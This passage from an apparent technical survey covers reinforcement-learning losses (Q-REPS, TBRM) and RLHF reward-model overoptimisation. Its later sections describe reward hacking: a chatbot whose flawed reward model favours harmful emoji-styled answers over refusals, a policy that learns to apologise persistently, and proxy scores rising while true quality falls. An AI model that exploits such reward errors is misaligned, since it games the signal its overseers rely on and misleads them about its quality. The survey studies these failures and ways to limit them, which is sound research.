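On a fixed batch, the sampled loss contains no unknown expectations. With linear features it is also convex, so a solver can find its minimum as accurately as needed. Bas-Serrano and colleagues minimise it with an algorithm called MinMax-Q-REPS, based on the identity

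$$\min_\theta\hat{\mathcal G}(\theta)=\min_\theta\max_z\;\sum_{n=1}^N z(n)\Big(\hat b_n-\frac1\eta\log\big(Nz(n)\big)\Big)+(1-\gamma)\sum_s\nu_0(s)V_\theta(s),$$

where $z$ is a probability distribution over the recorded transitions. They describe this as a game. One player, the sampler, chooses $z$ to make the objective large, and the other, the learner, changes $\theta$ to make it small. The logarithm penalises the sampler for concentrating on a few transitions.

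Each step has two parts:

1. The learner draws a transition $(s,a,s')$ from $z$, a starting state $\bar s$, and actions $a'$ and $\bar a$ from the softmax policy at $s'$ and $\bar s$. It then moves $\theta$ against the direction $\gamma\varphi(s',a')-\varphi(s,a)+(1-\gamma)\varphi(\bar s,\bar a)$. On average, this raises the estimates that are below their backups and lowers the values at the start.
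2. The sampler shifts weight towards transitions with a large $\hat b_n$. It can jump straight to the best response, with weights proportional to $e^{\eta\hat b_n}$, or move there gradually.

If four transitions have errors of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the best response gives the first one 71% of the weight at $\eta=1$ but only 29% at $\eta=0.1$. Bas-Serrano and colleagues found that the best response was too aggressive in some cases and that gradual updates were more stable.

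They compare the method to prioritised experience replay, a 2016 technique that trains more often on transitions with large TD errors. Prioritised replay usually ranks transitions by the absolute size of the error, whereas this sampler uses the sign, favouring transitions whose backup is above the estimate and neglecting those whose backup is below it. The sampler's weighting also follows from the loss, while prioritised replay adds a weighting to an existing loss.

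The learner's update is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the loss on the recorded batch, but not of the gradient of the true loss. The bias of order $\eta$ remains even if the solver converges perfectly, so a flat training curve doesn't show that the true optimisation error is small.

### Experiments with Q-REPS

Bas-Serrano and colleagues tested MinMax-Q-REPS on eight small environments, including chains of states, a windy grid world and CartPole, where a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. They compared it with DQN, a version of REPS with a separate parametric policy, and the policy-optimisation algorithms PPO and VMPO, running each algorithm 50 times with different random seeds. MinMax-Q-REPS performed better than the others or about as well in every environment.

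Seven of the environments used one indicator feature per state-action pair. For CartPole, the features came from a randomly initialised layer of 200 units, and the algorithm trained only the layer above it. No experiment trained a full neural network.

The experiments also used settings that the theory doesn't cover. The discount factor was 1 in all seven tabular environments, which makes the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the guarantee infinite. In two of them, $\eta$ was 2.5 and 5, so the condition $\eta B\le1$ can't hold, because $B$ is at least 1. The good returns therefore support the algorithm without testing the theorems.

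Another experiment varied $\alpha$, which controls how sharply the softmax policy responds to the Q-values. As $\alpha$ grew, the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions shrank almost like $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha=100$ the sample-based algorithm still found the right action, but at $\alpha=1{,}000$ estimation noise reversed the order of the actions and the policy became poor. The identity in the previous section explains why a small loss does little to rule this out. The divergence between the ideal and actual policies is at most $\alpha$ times the optimisation error, so at $\alpha=1{,}000$ an error of 0.001 allows a divergence of 1, which is more than the divergence between a policy that always takes one of two actions and a policy that chooses between them with equal probability.

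The algorithm still faces two practical obstacles in larger problems. It needs samples from the discounted occupancy measure, which are easy to collect only if one can restart the environment at will. It also has to store the sum of all past Q-functions, which has to be approximated when using neural networks.

Viano and colleagues trained neural networks with a closely related loss for imitation learning. Learning from fixed expert data, their method was competitive with the best existing methods on three control tasks and reached expert level in the Atari game Pong with 200,000 recorded expert decisions. When it could also interact with the environment, it did well on CartPole and Acrobot, but not as well as IQ-Learn, an earlier imitation method. These results show that the loss is usable with neural networks, but the experiments reported returns, so they don't show how closely the networks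 approached the loss's minimum.

### Separating optimisation failures from data failures

Another approach is to measure how well an algorithm uses the experience it has collected, without looking at the loss. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compares the learned policy's average return with the best returns seen during training. A large gap means the algorithm found good behaviour but failed to learn it, while a small gap means the data are the limiting factor. The best returns are taken from the top 5% of all episodes, the top 5% of recent episodes or, in a deterministic environment, the single best sequence of actions.

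Berseth tested DQN and PPO with four random seeds per experiment. The best experience typically had a return two to three times that of the learned policy. The gap was small on HalfCheetah, an easy task for current algorithms, and large on the hard Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states raised the returns but also widened the gap, so the algorithms left more of their good experience unused.

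In random environments, part of such a gap is due to luck. If the machine's owner always operates it, one run in 16 lasts at least five periods and returns at least 10.1, about twice the average of 5. This policy is already optimal, so better optimisation could not close that gap.

The deterministic tests avoid this problem, because an agent could repeat the best sequence exactly. Berseth still found a gap in two of them, simplified versions of the Atari games Breakout and Space Invaders. But part of the gap came from the random actions that DQN takes to explore. Without those actions, the policy did much better, and in Breakout it came close to the average of the top 5% of episodes.

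The measure also can't distinguish a failed optimisation from a loss with the wrong minimum. In the first section, exactly minimising the mean squared TD error gave operating the machine a value of 3.46, so the owner sold it for 4 even though the data included long, profitable runs. Berseth's measure would show a large gap here, although the optimisation error is zero.

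## What follows for other learned systems trained on proxies?

Deriving a loss from the return keeps training aimed at the given reward and in some cases makes the optimisation error easier to track, but it can't reveal or correct a reward that differs from what people want. This limitation matters most for systems that learn their reward from human judgements, as many language models do, because a learned reward can be accurate on its own data and still lead to a bad policy.

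### Three gaps between a loss and what people want

- The **optimisation error** is the loss reached minus the lowest possible loss.
- The **objective gap** is the regret, under the given reward, that remains when the loss is at its minimum.
- The **reward gap** is the difference between a policy's return under the given reward and its value to people.

The mean squared TD error has an objective gap, since minimising it exactly led the machine's owner to sell, with a regret of 1. Q-REPS narrows that gap by deriving its loss from the return, and duality then bounds the optimisation error, but neither step affects the reward gap.

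Suppose each period of operation also causes pollution that costs the neighbours 1, and the reward leaves this out. The true value of operating forever is then $x = 2 + 0.4x$, or 3.33, which is less than the 4 from selling. An algorithm with no optimisation error and no objective gap still keeps the machine running and loses 0.67 in true value. Its training loss, Bellman error and measured return are the same as if the pollution didn't exist.

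### Low error in the reward model, high regret in the policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is meant to close the reward gap by learning the reward. People compare pairs of responses, and a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) asked when a small error in the reward model guarantees a good policy. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\hat R$ the learned reward and $D$ the distribution of the reward model's training data. They measure the error of $\hat R$ as its average over $D$, divided by the range of $R$. They call $D$ safe if every $\hat R$ with an error of at most $\epsilon$ leads to a policy with a relative regret below $L$. Relative regret is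 regret divided by the difference between the best and worst possible returns, so the worst policy has a relative regret of 1.

Their positive result is that any distribution that includes every state-action pair is safe for a small enough $\epsilon$. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives a sufficient condition:

$$\epsilon \;<\; \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range}(J)}{\text{range}(R)}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L.$$

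No proof can raise this threshold by more than a factor of $\sqrt2$. The threshold is proportional to the probability of the rarest state-action pair, which is tiny in any large problem.

The negative result fixes $\epsilon$ in advance. If some policy has a relative regret of at least $L$ and visits only state-action pairs that together make up less than a share $\epsilon$ of the data distribution $D$, then $D$ is unsafe. A reward model can overrate those few pairs while being exact on all the others, and the policy that maximises it will visit them.

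Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, and some, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji, are very rare in the training data. Suppose a refusal has a true reward of 1, a harmful answer has a true reward of 0, and the emoji style makes up 0.1% of the data. A reward model that gives the emoji answer 1.1 and is otherwise exact has an average error of only 0.0011. The policy that maximises this learned reward always gives the harmful answer, so its relative regret is 1. Under the condition above, guaranteeing even a relative regret below 1 requires an average error below 0.0007.

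More data on the emoji style would fix this case, but the chatbot could use another harmful style. If at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies share no state-action pairs, every data distribution is unsafe. For a tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.01$, a hundred harmful styles that don't overlap are enough, because at least one of them must make up 1% of the data or less.

Distribution shift causes the problem. The reward model's error is an average over the training data, but optimising the policy shifts its responses towards those that the reward model overrates. The analysis is a worst case, since it doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce such a reward model. Fluri calls the results weak evidence that current alignment techniques aren't ready for high-stakes use. The mismatch does have some empirical support, though. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes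 reward models that reason before they score a response. They consistently did better than simpler ones on validation tasks, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy was trained against them.

### What a penalty towards a reference policy changes

RLHF usually subtracts a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is normally the language model before this stage of training. Fluri and colleagues prove that, with this penalty, the new policy is better than the reference if the reward error is small enough, unless the reference is already optimal for the penalised true reward. But their negative result also applies with the penalty, and RLHF remains unsafe if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives some bad response a low enough probability.

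The penalty is too weak because it grows with the logarithm of an answer's rarity, while the answer's weight in the reward model's average error shrinks in proportion to its probability. With penalty weight $\lambda$, the trained policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat R/\lambda}$. In the chatbot example, suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and the reference policy gives the emoji answer with probability 0.001 and otherwise refuses. For the emoji answer to reach a probability of one half, the reward model must score it $0.1 \times \ln 999 = 0.69$ higher than a refusal, which requires an average error of 0.0017. If the answer is a thousand times rarer, the required gap only doubles to 1.38, while the average error falls to 0.0000024.

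A penalty based on the $\chi^2$ divergence behaves differently. This divergence is the average, under the new policy, of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, minus 1. With the same weight of 0.1, the reward model must score the emoji answer about 100 higher when its probability is 0.001, and about 100,000 higher when it is one in a million. The average error is about 0.1 in both cases, which is much easier to notice. But the penalty discourages good rare answers just as strongly.

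### How far the likeness to Bellman errors goes

These results resemble the earlier ones on missing transitions and concentrability, and part of the resemblance is exact. Write $\mathcal T_R$ and $\mathcal T_{\hat R}$ for the optimal-control backups with the true and the learned reward. For any Q-function,

$$Q-\mathcal T_RQ \;=\; \big(Q-\mathcal T_{\hat R}Q\big)+\big(\hat R-R\big).$$

The Bellman error under the true reward equals the Bellman error under the learned reward, which training can measure, plus the reward model's error. If training drives the measurable part to zero, only $\hat R - R$ remains. The three-bracket proof then applies unchanged and bounds regret by $2C/(1-\gamma)$ times the average reward error on the data, where $C$ is the concentrability coefficient. Since $C$ can't exceed $1/\min D$, this gives the safety condition of Fluri and colleagues with a factor of 2 in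 place of $\sqrt2$.

Fitting a reward model is in one respect the easier task, because it is ordinary supervised learning. This means there is no double-sampling problem, and an error on one response doesn't spread to others through a backup.

The similarity does not extend to what new data can repair. Trying an action supplies a missing transition, and the observed result is correct because it comes from the environment, whereas a missing reward label requires someone to judge the response. If the judges prefer confident mistakes to honest uncertainty, more comparisons train the reward model to match that preference more precisely, and no concentrability coefficient measures the harm.

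The guarantees for Q-REPS assume linear features and the correct reward, so they don't hold for language models trained with RLHF and apply there only by analogy.

### Linking the training loss to a guarantee in post-training

There is now more theory about the other two gaps, if the reward is taken as given. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study the use of reinforcement learning to improve a language model after its initial training. They treat a whole response as one action and measure the starting model by its response coverage, the average of 1 divided by its probability of giving a best response. A model that solves every problem one time in six has a coverage of 6.

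A good starting model doesn't guarantee that training will steadily make the best response more likely. In one constructed problem with a coverage of at most 6, REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, makes the best response exponentially unlikely before its probability recovers. The average reward rises throughout, and the failure occurs even with exact gradients and a KL penalty towards the starting model.

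Their remedy is to make the latest policy $\pi_t$ the reference at the start of each round, as Q-REPS does. The ideal next policy is proportional to $\pi_t\,e^{\eta r}$, where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. Taking logarithms gives

$$\frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} = r(x,y)-b(x),$$

where $b(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. An algorithm can therefore approach the ideal policy by regression, fitting the scaled log-ratio on the left to the reward. Huang and colleagues subtract the average over responses from both sides, which removes $b$, and call the remaining mean squared difference $\text{MSE}_t$. If in each of $T$ rounds

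$$\text{MSE}_t(\pi_{t+1})\le\frac{1}{4\eta^2T^2\big(C_{\text{base}}\log(eT)+e^{\eta S}\big)},$$

then the final policy's shortfall is at most $\log(2C_{\text{base}})/(\eta T)$. Here $C_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model's coverage and $S$ is the largest single fitting error.

Two practical losses relate to this quantity differently:

- **Rebel-OnPolicy** samples two responses to each prompt and fits the difference of their log-ratios to the difference of their rewards. Its expected loss is exactly $2\,\text{MSE}_t$.
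- **The Kimi-style loss**, used to train the Kimi language models, replaces $b$ with the average reward. Its expected loss is $\text{MSE}_t$ plus $1/\eta^2$ times the average squared KL divergence of the new policy from $\pi_t$.

Suppose a prompt has two responses with rewards 1 and 0, the current policy chooses them equally often, and $\eta=1$. The ideal policy gives the better response with probability 73%, and the Rebel loss is zero at that policy. The Kimi-style loss is smallest at about 71%, where it equals 0.012. Huang and colleagues control this small objective gap with a stronger penalty.

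When the model can represent the ideal policy, the minimum loss for Rebel-OnPolicy is known to be zero, so the loss on fresh responses directly estimates the optimisation error. This wasn't possible with the logistic Bellman error. However, the required accuracy is very high. With $C_{\text{base}}=6$, $\eta=1$, $S=1$ and 100 rounds, the shortfall is at most 0.025 only if $\text{MSE}_t$ stays below about $7\times10^{-7}$ in every round.

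The criterion holds for any sequence of policies, but the proofs that particular algorithms meet it with a reasonable amount of data assume the policies are linear in fixed features. They are therefore only a guide for full neural networks.

The remedy also weakens the usual protection against a faulty reward, which is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. After $t$ exact rounds, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{t\eta r}$, the same as after one round with a penalty $t$ times weaker. With $\eta=1$, 100 rounds are equivalent to one round with a penalty weight of 0.01. In the chatbot example, a mistaken preference of 0.07 for the emoji answer would then be enough, instead of 0.69. Huang and colleagues assume that the observed rewards are correct, so their theorems don't address this risk.

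### Bellman residuals for reasoning models

Work on language models has also revived Bellman residual minimisation. A state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so transitions are deterministic and the double-sampling problem disappears. The problem can return in conversations or when a model uses tools, because the next state then depends on a reply the model doesn't control.

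Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, use the model's logits, its raw scores for each possible next token, as Q-values. The value $V$ of a state is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its logits. Reasoning tasks usually give a reward only for the complete response, so the method (TBRM) adds up the Bellman errors of all tokens before squaring. The intermediate values cancel, which leaves

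$$\Big(V_\theta(s_1)+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}-\frac{r(\tau)}{\beta}\Big)^2$$

for a response $\tau$ with reward $r(\tau)$ and penalty weight $\beta$. This is the same regression as in the previous section, with a learned $V_\theta(s_1)$ in the role of $b$ and a fixed reference policy. Because the reference is fixed, the convergence guarantee of Huang and colleagues doesn't cover it.

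TBRM has its own theorem. If the model can represent the optimal Q-function, the lowest possible loss is zero, and with high probability the shortfall in penalised return is at most of order

$$\sqrt{H\,C\Big(\beta^2\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\frac{H^2\dim(\Theta)}{n}\Big)}.$$

$H$ is the length of the response, $C$ is a coverage coefficient, $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the optimisation error, $\dim(\Theta)$ is a measure of the model's complexity and $n$ is the number of responses. Yuan and colleagues prove that the data need only cover individual states and actions, even though errors are summed over a whole response. Covering whole responses would be exponentially hard.

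The theorem links the loss to the return, but its guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With $H=2{,}048$, $C=10$ and a complexity of only 1, the data term alone requires more than $3\times10^{13}$ responses to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Yuan and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 17,400 mathematics problems, using a program to check the final answers. They compared TBRM with PPO and with GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The table shows average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks.

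| Method (responses per prompt) | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.8% | 25.8% |
| PPO (1) | 32.9% | 41.9% |
| TBRM (1) | 33.8% | 42.9% |
| GRPO (4) | 34.6% | 44.1% |
| TBRM (4) | 35.3% | 45.4% |

The gains are small and uneven. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, for example, the larger model scored 24.1% with TBRM and 25.4% with PPO, using one response per prompt. TBRM did use a third less memory than PPO and 22.5% less training time. The theory allows training on data from any policy, but these experiments don't test that because each batch came from the current model. The reward gap is also unusually small here, because a program can check whether a final answer is right.

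### Quality that falls while the reward rises

Where no such check exists, recent experiments have repeatedly found a reward gap that grows during training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained small reward models on its choices. In the first round of training, the policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model had learned to overrate apologies, the policy apologised persistently, and training collapsed.

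The same pattern occurs when a model is trained on scores that a language model assigns using a written list of criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way and regularly had a stronger judge grade its answers too. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. A constant bias in either judge can't explain scores that move in opposite directions, though a bias that changes with the policy could. Randomly leaving out half the criteria at each step reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4.

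A proxy can fail like this even if it isn't a learned model. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a reward for behaviour that looked busy, well formatted and grounded in sources reached about 0.50 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal-reasoning model's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points as its proxy reward rose and its answers gained citations and legal jargon.

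### When an imperfect proxy is good enough

A proxy can be wrong and still harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks all responses correctly, so picking the response it scores highest can't systematically lower quality. The Q-values of 60 and 59.9 in the one-state example were harmless for the same reason.

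Fresh data also helps. Wolf and colleagues repeated the process four times, collecting new comparisons from the latest policy each time. The gap between the learned and gold scores narrowed, and the gold score stayed positive even far from the starting model. Pooling all the comparisons and restarting the policy from the original model worked best. Policies that continued from an over-optimised one often failed to recover. Improvement slowed after about three rounds, and a small gap remained.

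How far to optimise depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. For $p=1$ and 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 13.3, so a larger KL budget can't raise this limit. Doubling the data raises it by less than 3%. With well-chosen comparisons and a suitable starting policy, a proxy can achieve a gain of the same order, and it doesn't collapse at larger budgets. The formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model closely, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation.

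Other guarantees depend on coverage. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) derives a bound on the shortfall. The bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ data points but grows with the square of a coverage coefficient.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a guarantee that doesn't require the proxy to be accurate everywhere. They assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r>0$ on the state-action pairs that a base policy visits. Standardise both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under that policy. The proxy is then $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an uncorrelated noise term. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average noise to at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. Therefore

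$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the bound with a model that gives three responses with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Quality and proxy score have a correlation of 0.88, yet the worst response has the highest proxy score. A policy that always gives the worst response has a $\chi^2$ of 49, and the bound guarantees a quality of only 0.37. A policy that always gives the best response has a $\chi^2$ of about 1, and the bound guarantees 0.83. Maximising the bound instead of the proxy therefore favours the best response.

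Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalties on occupancy measures achieved a higher true reward than the usual penalties on action probabilities in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose regulation and RLHF. The $\chi^2$ penalty was less sensitive to its weight than the KL penalty. These results don't contradict Fluri and colleagues, whose counterexamples rely on responses that are rare under the reference policy and so have a very large $\chi^2$.

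According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the right strength for the penalty is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation. Estimating $r$ still requires reliable judgements of the true reward, but only for behaviour the base policy already produces, so people can make them before optimisation begins.
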